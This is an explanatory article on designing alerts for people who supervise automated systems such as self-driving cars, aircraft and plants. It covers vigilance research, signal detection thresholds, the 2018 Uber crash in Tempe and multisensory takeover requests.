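# Alerts for the human operators of autonomous systems: giving people enough time to understand, decide and act

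## Why a machine that does the routine work must be able to call its operator

An alert is any signal from an automated system that is meant to get a person's attention. Cars, airliners, chemical plants and hospital monitors raise alerts, and more recently so do AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). The operator is the person who supervises such a system and may have to step in, such as a driver, pilot, control-room worker, nurse or on-call engineer. People in process plants and hospitals mostly call alerts "alarms".

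Suppose a driver is reading a book on the motorway while the car steers and brakes by itself. Roadworks ahead close the lane, and the car's software cannot handle the closure. The car has to detect the problem and issue a takeover request, an alert that asks the driver to resume driving. The driver then has to notice the alert, understand what it is about, decide what to do, such as braking or changing lanes, and act. The action still has to take effect, and a car at motorway speed needs time and distance to stop. A failure at any of these stages makes the earlier ones useless. For example, a well-timed alert does little for a driver who cannot see what is wrong, and a driver who makes the right decision two seconds too late will still hit the barrier.

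### From controlling to watching

A person driving by hand has to look at the road to keep the car in its lane, and so sees traffic cones without being told about them. Once the car steers itself, the driver has no immediate reason to look. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews and similar teams, describes the general change as a shift from active controller to supervisor. Instruments may do the detecting under normal conditions, but human watchfulness matters again when they malfunction or something unusual happens. People are bad at watching for such rare events.

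The evidence for this goes back to the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more blips as a flight wore on, although they were well trained and motivated. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Mackworth built an imitation of the job, which *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes as a blank clock face with a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches along the rim every second and occasionally jumped 0.6 inches instead. The observer had to press a key at each double jump, for up to two hours. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) reports that there were 12 double jumps in 20 minutes.

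*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then more slowly. Most later experiments with other tasks found the same pattern. A 1974 review of those experiments, cited by See, found that the decline ended 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

A drop of ten percent is smaller than the experiment's reputation might suggest (Shalev calls the decline drastic). But signals were far more frequent in the laboratory than they are in some real jobs. Twelve signals in 20 minutes is one every 100 seconds, whereas See mentions sentries who stand six-hour watches for weeks without a single significant event. In the studies that *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews, people detected a smaller share of the signals when signals were rarer, and those who had practised with rare signals went on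 doing worse even after the signals became frequent. Nobody can run a laboratory watch long enough to test how well people detect a fault that comes once a year, so applying the clock results to the motorway is an extrapolation, though it's hard to see why people would do better there.

The same chapter, however, reports experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline over time. They still missed signals, but at a steadier rate. The half-hour decline is therefore common but not universal, and it is safer to say that people miss rare signals and usually miss more of them as the watch goes on.

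Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, set out three candidates from 75 years of research. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal. They may become more reluctant to report a signal when in doubt. Or they may stop attending to the display for stretches of time, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two. The driver with the book has stopped looking, so the useful question there is how to get the driver to look again.

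In one condition of Mackworth's own experiment, observers watched the clock while also waiting for a telephone message. The only message came after an hour and told them to try harder. Shalev reports that detection rose sharply when it arrived. In another condition, observers had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The experimenters had warned them to be on high alert at that point, but this had no effect. Klein and Feltmate interpret the results as showing that a salient interruption, such as the call or a half-hour break, restores performance, while urging people to be attentive does not. The comparison is not clean, because the phone message both interrupted the observers and urged them on. But the danger-zone briefing only urged them, so its failure suggests that the ringing of the phone mattered more than the words. Merely waiting for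 the call also made people worse at watching the clock overall.

Mackworth's observers worked without automation. The classic experiment on how people perform when a machine does the detecting is reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people each flew a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the routine caught stayed constant, either high or low; for others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant automation were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation kept changing.

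When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This does not quite fit the clock test result, perhaps partly because the sessions lasted half an hour rather than two hours. It also changes the diagnosis, because the trouble in this experiment came from competition between watching and other work. Parasuraman and colleagues were right to put "complacency" in quotation marks, since it sounds like a vice. Someone with two jobs to do by hand and a third that a machine is handling steadily will look at the third less often. On most days this is a sensible use of attention, both for this person and for the driver with the book.

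### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation undermines operators' competence as well as their attention, so they may not take over smoothly even once somebody points out the problem. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who worked on process control, and her short paper is still the usual starting point for the subject.

Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to automate as much as they can, and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they include handling abnormal conditions, where something has already gone wrong. So the operator, whom the designer thought too unreliable for the easy cases, must handle the hard ones without the practice that the easy cases used to give.

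Bainbridge works this out for three things an operator needs, the most obvious of which is manual skill. An experienced process operator can change a setting with few movements and bring the plant smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced operator repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be skilled at manual control. When the plant then swings about, the operator also can't easily tell whether the cause is the fault or his own clumsy corrections.

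Operators also need to know how the process works. People recall such knowledge well if they use it often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing the results, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, because their successors would not have that experience.

The operator also needs a current picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Manual operators, she observed, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly can act only on minimal information until they have had time to check and think.

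The most successful automated systems rarely need human help, so their operators get little practice in dealing with trouble. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that these systems may need the largest investment in training.

Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own. She drew on studies of process operators and on vigilance research, and some of her claims are stronger than that evidence supports. For example, she says that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, whereas Mackworth's observers got about 10 percent worse in half an hour. Her argument about skill does not depend on that claim. It assumes only that unused skills fade and that emergencies demand more skill than routine work, and neither assumption is very controversial. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) thought the ironies still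 relevant enough to re-examine, using case studies from three domains that depend on critical technology.

### Watching on request

Bainbridge concludes that if people can't be relied on to watch for rare faults, an automatic alarm system connected to sound signals must do it. This is the basic case for alerts. A machine can compare a reading with a limit every second for a year without getting worse at it, while the operator does other things and attends when called. Responding to alerts also suits people better than watching for faults, because a designer can make an alert far more conspicuous than the fault behind it, and people detect strong, lasting signals better than faint, brief ones.

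The drawback is that the driver now depends on the alert as well as the car. A driver who reads instead of watching the road needs the car to drive properly and the alert to sound when it doesn't. The driver takes silence to mean that all is well, but the alert would also be silent if it had failed or if its designers hadn't anticipated the fault.

Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system is not working. The operator won't, for the same reasons that made the alarm necessary. Plant managers had tried making operators keep a written log of the readings, but, as she remarks, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." She suggested adding alarms on alarms where necessary. That helps, but someone still has to notice when the second alarm fails.

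Bainbridge also describes how good automation can hide evidence of a fault. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, a controller can keep it full by pumping harder. The gauge shows a normal level until the pump reaches its limit, and then the level suddenly drops. An alarm on the level alone would sound only once the pump could no longer compensate. The automation therefore also has to monitor its own controls for unusual movements, and Bainbridge adds that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than gracefully.

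Nor does watching on request always get rid of the vigil. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network security analysts, whose software condenses suspicious traffic into a list of alerts for them to investigate one by one. Most turn out to be false, and going through them is itself monotonous work that demands sustained attention. The analysts have swapped one thing to watch for another. (Alerts that keep coming to nothing also lose their hold on people, an effect with the name of alert fatigue.)

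### What the operator has to recover, and how fast

After noticing an alert, the operator still needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The driver who looks up from the book perceives orange cones and a lorry in the next lane. The driver then has to understand that the lane ends and that the car will not merge by itself, and to anticipate that the lorry will be alongside just when the lane runs out, so braking is the better choice.

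An operator without this picture is out of the loop. The machine has been observing, deciding and acting on its own, so the operator no longer knows the current state of things well enough to step in. A driver can be out of the loop even while watching the road. Bainbridge's operators came in early to get a feel for the plant, which put them back in the loop before they touched anything, but a driver does not have a quarter of an hour to do the same.

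An alert is a safeguard only if a person can still change the outcome when it sounds. Suppose an automated car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) issues a takeover request 240 metres before a road closure, which is eight seconds away at that speed. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 64 metres, so a driver who means to stop has to start braking within the first 176 metres, or just under six seconds. This is the time budget, the time from the start of the alert to the last moment at which the operator's action can still prevent harm. The operator has to notice the alert, understand it, decide what to do and act within that time. Otherwise the request can't prevent the crash, though it may affect who is blamed for it.

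Bainbridge made the same distinction for industrial plants. Operators can shut a process down manually if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. When failures develop somewhat faster, responses that operators have practised repeatedly on a simulator may give them more time. Failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, the plant should not be built.

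### Who may look away from the road

The kind of automation determines whether the driver may read. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and the important difference for alerts is who has to watch the road.

Up to Level 2, the driver must supervise the system throughout and correct its mistakes, with or without an alert. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, and on a quiet motorway it may seem to need no help, which makes the driver's task uncomfortably close to watching Mackworth's clock. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach a safe state without help, under limited conditions at Level 4 and wherever a person could drive at Level 5, so a passenger who sleeps through an alert should come to no harm.

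Level 3 lies between them. The car does all of the driving under certain conditions, for instance on particular motorways. The driver may look away during that time but has to stay ready to take over when the car requests it. The driver with the book is at Level 3, and how safely that driver can read depends on how well the takeover request works.

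## Deciding when to raise an alert

The car has to decide when to interrupt the driver who is reading the book. This is hard because its sensors aren't always right. At 100 metres a plastic bag can look like a rock to a camera, and a pedestrian walking towards the kerb may or may not stop there. If the car sounds an alert at the first sign of trouble, many of its alerts will be pointless. If it waits for better evidence, the driver has less time to act.

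### A threshold on uncertain evidence

A typical detector turns its evidence into a score that tends to be higher when there is danger. It raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Each check has one of four outcomes. If there is danger, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no danger, an alert is a false alert and silence is correct.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of 1950s work on signals in noisy communication channels, is the standard way to analyse such decisions. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a street on a foggy night, who hears possible footsteps and sees a possible outline. The strength of the evidence that somebody is there varies even when the street is always empty, because the fog shifts and nerve cells fire irregularly. The strengths for an empty street therefore form a bell curve, and those for an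 occupied street form another, further up the scale. If the curves overlap, no threshold can separate them perfectly.

The detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves divided by their standard deviation. If d′ is 1.7, a threshold halfway between the centres catches 80 percent of the dangers and gives a false alert on 20 percent of the safe occasions. Lowering the threshold until the detector catches 99 percent of the dangers raises the false alert rate to 73 percent. A detector with a d′ of 4.65 can catch 99 percent with a false alert rate of 1 percent. Better sensors or software can raise d′, whereas moving the threshold only exchanges misses for false alerts.

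### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common the danger is and how much harm each kind of error does. Let *m* be the harm from a miss (compared with a hit) and *c* the harm from a false alert (compared with correct silence). If the probability of danger, given the evidence, is *q*, the expected harm is *qm* from silence and (1 − *q*)*c* from an alert. An alert is better when *q* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *m*). For example, if a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alert, the detector should raise an alert whenever the probability of danger exceeds one in a thousand.

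A detector has a score rather than a probability, so Landy states the rule in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is when there is danger than when there is none. With *p* as the base rate, meaning the share of checks on which danger is present, the detector should raise an alert when

likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*c* / *m*)

For a rare danger the first factor is large, so the detector should raise an alert only on strong evidence. The second factor is small when a miss is much worse than a false alert, and weak evidence should then be enough. Both conditions hold in Landy's example of airport baggage screening, where bombs are extremely rare and missing one would be a disaster. If the base rate is 0.001 and a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alert, the two factors cancel and the best threshold is halfway between the curves.

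Landy adds that people seem to be bad at choosing a threshold when the probability of danger is far from 50%. Engineers can calculate one instead, but they need a value for *c*. It should be higher than the value of a second of the operator's attention, because false alerts also add to alert fatigue. The harm each one does therefore depends on how many others the operator has had.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

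The threshold rule can recommend a detector whose alerts are nearly all false. Suppose that a detector catches a fraction *h* of the dangers and raises a false alert on a fraction *f* of the safe occasions. Hits then make up *ph* of all checks, and false alerts make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of alerts that report a real danger, known as the positive predictive value, is therefore

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

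A detector with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alert rate of 0.01 has a d′ of 4.65, which would be very good. If the base rate is 0.001, 100,000 checks will include 100 dangers, and the detector will catch 99 of them. It will also raise an alert on 1 percent of the other 99,900 checks, which is 999 false alerts. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, about 9 percent, will be real.

Catching the one remaining danger would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alert rate has to fall to about 0.001, a tenth of what it was. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* about systems that warn drivers of an impending collision, which cheap, reliable radar had made look promising. They pointed out that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low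 false alarm rate would give mostly false warnings.

The designer could raise the threshold until the false alert rate is 0.001. The same detector (d′ still 4.65) would then catch 94 percent of dangers instead of about 99 percent, and about 48 percent of its alerts would be real. By the threshold rule, this setting is right if a miss is about 29 times as bad as a false alert, and wrong if it is 999 times as bad. Someone who objects that 91 percent of alerts are false at the lower threshold therefore has to argue either that false alerts do more harm than the designer assumed or that the detector should be better.

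A low false alert rate per check can also mean many false alerts per hour when the checks come in quick succession. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tests a cue that uses sound to warn of hidden hazards on the road. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1, 2 or 5 percent of the short stretches of sound it checked, the system produced 58, 107 or 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. The recordings contained only about six minutes of such driving, so the lowest rate is based on six alarms, but even half that rate would probably lead people to switch the system off.

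Even the 9 percent of alerts that are real are not all useful. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which correspond to no threat and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which go off in situations that the algorithm rates as hazardous but the driver does not. For example, a collision warning may be unnecessary if the driver has already seen the car ahead braking to turn off. Such a warning is a nuisance alert, meaning that it is correct but leaves the driver nothing to do.

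### Why an earlier alert is more often wrong

So far the threshold has applied to a single moment, but evidence about a hazard usually builds up over several seconds. An earlier alert gives the driver more time and distance, which makes avoiding the hazard more likely, but the alert is also more likely to be unnecessary. The sensors may be wrong, or the hazard may go away by itself. Jones's MIT master's thesis, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, calls this the fundamental trade-off in collision warning.

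Suppose 1,000 pedestrians each walk towards a road as a car approaches at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), and ten of them step out in front of it. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 16 metres to stop. The pedestrian numbers are invented, but the stopping distance follows from the car's speed and deceleration.

| Time before impact | What the sensors show | Alerts per 1,000 pedestrians | Share that are real | Time left to start braking |
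|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Walking towards the kerb | 1,000 | 1% | 4.9 seconds |
| 3 seconds | At the kerb and not slowing | 40 | 25% | 1.9 seconds |
| 1 second | In the car's lane | 11 | 91% | None |

An alert at six seconds gives the driver plenty of time but is wrong 99 times in 100, while an alert at one second is nearly always right but comes too late to stop the car. Three seconds may be the best compromise, although three in four alerts are still false and 1.9 seconds is not long for a driver who has to look up from a book. A better detector would help more than any choice of alert time. If it could identify at six seconds which pedestrians had not noticed the car, it could avoid most of the alerts about the others.

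*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* measures a similar trade-off in finance. This 2026 paper forecasts the start of rare episodes in securities up to ten trading days ahead. The model caught 11.5 percent of the episodes with a target of half a false alert per security per year, 24.1 percent with a target of one, and 42.5 percent with a target of two. The median warning grew only from 5.4 to 6.5 trading days. Lowering the alert threshold to allow more false alerts therefore mainly let the model catch episodes it would otherwise have missed. If many of those came with short warnings, they would have held the median down.

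So nobody should judge a detector by its speed alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which compares ways of predicting when a robot will fail at a task, points out that a detector can get a very short detection time by flagging every attempt immediately.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

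The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact, and classified her as a vehicle. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the software classified her as an unknown object. Over the next few seconds it switched between vehicle and unknown object several times, then changed the classification to bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

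Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane, although she was walking steadily towards the car's path. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not sound an alert. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced this "action suppression" because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When the second was over, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, so it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned to slow down gradually.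 The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Uber's worry was reasonable for braking. An emergency stop for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end crash, and real emergencies were rare. Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times, so a detector with one false alert in every hundred trips would have produced about 500 false alerts. But the delay held back the audible alert as well as the brakes. A needless beep does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, so by the threshold rule the car should have beeped on much weaker evidence than it needed to brake.

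Sounding the alert at the start of the suppression would probably not have been enough. The car was about 22 metres away and needed about 21 to stop with its brakes fully applied, leaving almost no time to react. The larger fault occurred in the preceding seconds, when the software discarded evidence it already had. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to Uber, its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is a company's claim about a crash it had already studied, but the NTSB confirms that Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

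The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning, which was switched off whenever Uber's system drove. In Volvo's simulations, it would have alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, which by the same arithmetic leaves a little over a second to start braking. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and simulated only this crash, so we can't use the results to estimate how many false alerts the warning would have raised on the other trips.

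The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Earlier in the trip, this operator had taken control three seconds after an alert. It is at least plausible that she would have looked up in time if the system had alerted her four or five seconds before the crash, though one case is not enough to be sure.

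A car that could track where its operator was looking could also adjust its alert threshold to match. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, describes plans for a warning system that delays the alert, or makes it less intrusive, when the driver is already attending to the car ahead. That driver gains little from an alert, but a driver who is looking down should get one on weaker evidence. Uber's test car had a camera pointed at the operator, but according to the NTSB the company could only review the recordings afterwards, and rarely did.

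### Alerts that state how likely the danger is

A detector with one threshold either raises an alert or doesn't, so the operator can't tell whether a score that triggered an alert was barely above the threshold or far above it. A detector with more than one threshold can also indicate how likely the danger is. For example, a yellow light might mean that something is possibly wrong, and a red light that something is almost certainly wrong.

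In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea, which they called a likelihood alarm display. People did a tracking task while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and a simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. The graded alerts improved how people divided their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their attentional load. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people given likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms overall, but more of their responses go to true ones, particularly when they are busy.

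In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk counted the responses of 44 students to alerts in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals and decided whether to repair containers that an automatic check had flagged, with no other information about the containers. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and the check flagged 68; 43 percent of its alerts were real.

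The students who saw only one kind of alert responded to 38 of the 68. Another group saw 16 red alarms, 88 percent of which were real, and 52 yellow warnings, 29 percent of which were real. They responded to all of the alarms and 12 of the warnings. For a third group, the system split the warnings into amber and yellow. These students responded to all 16 alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings (50 percent real) and one of 34 yellow warnings (18 percent real). The graded systems led to fewer wrong decisions, but only because people made fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they failed to repair did not differ significantly.

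The students with three kinds of alert had more or less ignored the yellow ones, as if the system had a single, higher threshold. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) therefore compared the graded systems with a plain alarm set at that higher threshold, so that 69 percent of its alerts were real. People who used the plain alarm left fewer faulty containers unrepaired than people who used any of the other systems, although the alarm itself missed more of them.

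The arithmetic makes this less surprising. The alarm with the higher threshold flags about 23 of the 30 faulty containers, so people who repair everything it flags miss the other 7. The alarm with the lower threshold flags 29. But if people respond to only 38 of its 68 alerts and can't tell which are real, they will repair about 16 faulty containers and miss 14.

This is good evidence that a designer should judge the detector and the person together, but weaker evidence for high thresholds in general. The students lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, and when the penalties are equal, the threshold rule justifies an alert only if a fault is more likely than not. The lower threshold was therefore too low for this game, regardless of how the students responded to the alerts. In a plant where a missed fault can cause an explosion, people would have a much stronger reason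 to respond to an alert with a 43 percent chance of being right, and the seven faults missed at the higher threshold would matter much more. Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers who could be held responsible for unreported faults will build alarms that miss more of them, and suggest the alarm with three kinds of alert as a compromise.

Zirk and colleagues list a few studies that found no benefit, including *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), which examined alerts about conflicts between aircraft. Faults were also far more common in the plant experiments than in most real jobs. If danger is present in one check in a thousand rather than three in ten, even most red alarms may be false, unless the detector is far more sensitive than the one the students used (its d′ was 1.7).

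### Learned detectors with a limit on false alerts

Many newer detectors are neural networks that learn a danger score from data, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance of danger. The threshold rule also depends on how much harm false alerts and missed dangers cause, which is hard to estimate. Engineers therefore often choose a tolerable false alert rate first and then look for a threshold that stays within it.

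Conformal prediction is a popular method for setting the alert threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) applies it to early warnings that an AI agent will fail at its task. The developers run the agent on tasks that it completes successfully, record the highest danger score in each run and sort these scores. If they have 99 recorded runs and want false alerts in at most 10 percent of successful runs, they use the 90th lowest score as the threshold. If the next successful run is like the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it is above the threshold is at most 10 percent. The method works however the network produces the scores.

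If scores normally rise during a task, a fixed threshold may suit the start of the task badly. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore vary the threshold for robots during a task, following the usual pattern of scores in successful runs. Another option is to require two kinds of evidence. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alert only if both what the robot observes and what it is about to do look unusual. It caught 91 percent of failures. When either sign was enough to raise an alert, it caught all of them but very often raised false alarms.

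The guarantee limits the false alert rate *f*, but the operator cares about the share of alerts that are real. If one run in a thousand fails and the detector catches every failure, a 10 percent limit means that about 1 percent of its alerts are real. Raising that share to one half requires a limit of about 0.1 percent, and the method needs at least 999 successful runs to set a threshold for that limit. The guarantee also holds only if future runs resemble the recorded ones, which they may not when a robot moves to a new kitchen or a car to a new city.

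Some developers limit missed alerts instead. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for camera-based fire alarms. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) sorts alarms from intensive-care monitors and limits how many genuine ones the software may silence. On one set of alarms, the software silenced 1.5 percent of the genuine ones, and a guaranteed limit of 5 percent held in most of the trials. The guarantee was harder to obtain when the developers considered more sorting rules. When they first narrowed the candidate rules using separate data, the number of trials with a valid guarantee rose from 1 to 8 out of 15.

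*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a method that sets limits on both false alarms and failures not flagged in time. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the method does not choose a threshold. The designer then knows that the detector is not sensitive enough, and has to improve it or relax one of the limits.

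## Getting the operator's attention

An alert has to get the driver's attention. A driver who is reading a book could miss an amber symbol behind the steering wheel for a long time, even if the warning is accurate. The car can alert the driver through sight, sound or touch, and each fails in different circumstances.

### Sight, sound and touch

A visual alert can give the details of a fault and stay lit until the operator has read them, but only someone looking roughly towards it will notice it. Its position is therefore very important. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, advises aircraft makers in *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) to put the main warning lights in each pilot's primary field of view. The lights should be bright enough to attract attention in any lighting and at least one degree of visual angle across, which is about 1.6 centimetres from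 90 centimetres away. The most urgent messages should be larger and appear on the display that pilots scan constantly.

Some aircraft have a head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's forward view. A pilot using one focuses on the far distance and may miss a light on the instrument panel, so the FAA wants the most urgent warnings shown on both. For cars, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, cite research in which drivers with a head-up display reacted faster to events on the road than drivers with a dashboard screen, but they point out that someone absorbed in a phone may not respond to a warning on the windscreen. In an automated car, the best place for a visual takeover request is probably on whatever the driver is reading, but the car can put it there only if the driver is reading on the car's own screen.

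A sound reaches people wherever they are looking. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* notes that people react faster to sounds than to visual signals in aviation emergencies. But the sound has to stand out from background noise, which hides it most when the two share frequencies, so the FAA recommends frequencies that differ from the dominant cockpit noise. It accepts a starting level 20 to 30 decibels above that noise, which sounds roughly four to eight times as loud. A sudden start also attracts attention, but the FAA suggests letting the sound build up over 20 to 30 milliseconds, which still seems abrupt but is less startling.

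Making an alarm louder helps only up to a point. *P300 Event-Related Potential* reports that many pilots look for a way to silence a harsh alarm before they work out what it means. The FAA therefore also asks that alarms not be loud enough to interfere with the action the crew has to take.

Vibration works in a noisy cabin and wherever the operator is looking. It does need contact with the body, so a driver holding a book in both hands won't feel a vibrating steering wheel, and a vibrating seat would be a better choice. Touch also conveys little detail. A buzz in the seat can prompt the driver to look up, but the driver needs another signal to know why.

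### Combining the channels

Yoon and colleagues tested every combination of the three channels in 2019. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists the results by takeover time, defined as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. The table gives the means in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets.

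| Takeover request | Watching a video | Talking on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.42 (1.09) | 2.56 (1.10) |
| Vibration | 2.18 (1.33) | 2.49 (1.35) |
| Sound | 2.23 (1.27) | 2.32 (1.29) |
| Visual and vibration | 1.88 (0.80) | 2.15 (0.91) |
| Vibration and sound | 2.05 (0.99) | 2.18 (0.99) |
| Visual and sound | 1.97 (0.95) | 2.11 (1.08) |
| All three | 1.95 (1.07) | 2.22 (1.07) |

For drivers watching a video, adding sound and vibration to a visual request shortened takeover times by 0.47 seconds on average. A car at 30 metres a second covers 14 metres in that time, which could matter to a driver who has less than six seconds to start braking. But the standard deviation of the takeover times is more than twice as large as the gain. If the times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen driver given the three-channel request would be slower than one given the visual request nearly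 four times in ten. This is a rough estimate, because real takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers. Designing for the average driver will leave many people short of time, whichever channels the request uses.

People responded about 0.3 seconds faster on average when a request used two channels instead of one, whether they were watching a video or on the phone. Adding a third channel gave no clear further gain. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and likewise found shorter takeover times when the request used sound or vibration than when it was only visual or absent.

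Average response times also understate the value of a second channel, because it helps most when drivers miss the first one altogether. If drivers miss a light one time in ten and a sound one time in twenty, and the two failures are independent, they miss both one time in 200. The actual rate would probably be higher, because the same absorbing task can make a driver miss both, but two channels should still be safer than one.

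Since 2011, American rules have required any airliner cockpit alert that pilots must notice immediately to use at least two senses. The text is in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022). The aircraft maker Cessna objected that less urgent alerts did not always need two. The FAA replied in its final rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), that pilots need to know about the conditions behind such alerts at once, even if they can act later, and that a second sense helps ensure that they do.

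### Matching the signal to the urgency

The same rule sorts cockpit alerts into three categories:

| Category | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice immediately and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Notice, and possibly respond later | Any except red or green |

Sounds can convey urgency too. Edworthy, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, and her colleagues developed the idea of urgency mapping, in which the pitch, speed and loudness of an alert match the seriousness of the event. A car might play two slow, low notes when the washer fluid runs out and a fast, high, loud burst when the driver has to take over. The driver knows roughly how quickly to react before finding out what has happened.

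If every alert sounds urgent, the driver has to check each one to find out whether it can wait. The FAA faced a similar problem with colours. Airbus wanted an exception to an FAA rule so that it could use red flags on flight displays for failures that may require an immediate response. The FAA refused because pilots would have taken longer to respond while they worked out which red flags needed immediate action. The rule also limits the use of red, amber and yellow for purposes other than alerts, so that pilots do not become desensitised to them.

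The FAA was less strict about separating cautions from advisories. It proposed banning amber and yellow for advisories, but dropped the proposal after Boeing and Airbus pointed out that no known accident or incident had resulted from confusing the two. The absence of known accidents is fairly weak evidence. Still, the decision is easier to defend than an exception for red would have been, because a pilot who mistakes an advisory for a caution only looks at it sooner than necessary. Mistaking a caution for an advisory is worse, and the FAA still recommends separate colours where possible.

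More urgent signals do not always produce faster responses. Gomaa and colleagues describe a study by Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues in which drivers reacted quickly to urgent takeover requests on straight roads, but on curves responded more slowly to urgent requests than to non-urgent ones. Perhaps drivers on a curve wanted to work out how to steer before they took the wheel, in which case the delay may have been sensible.

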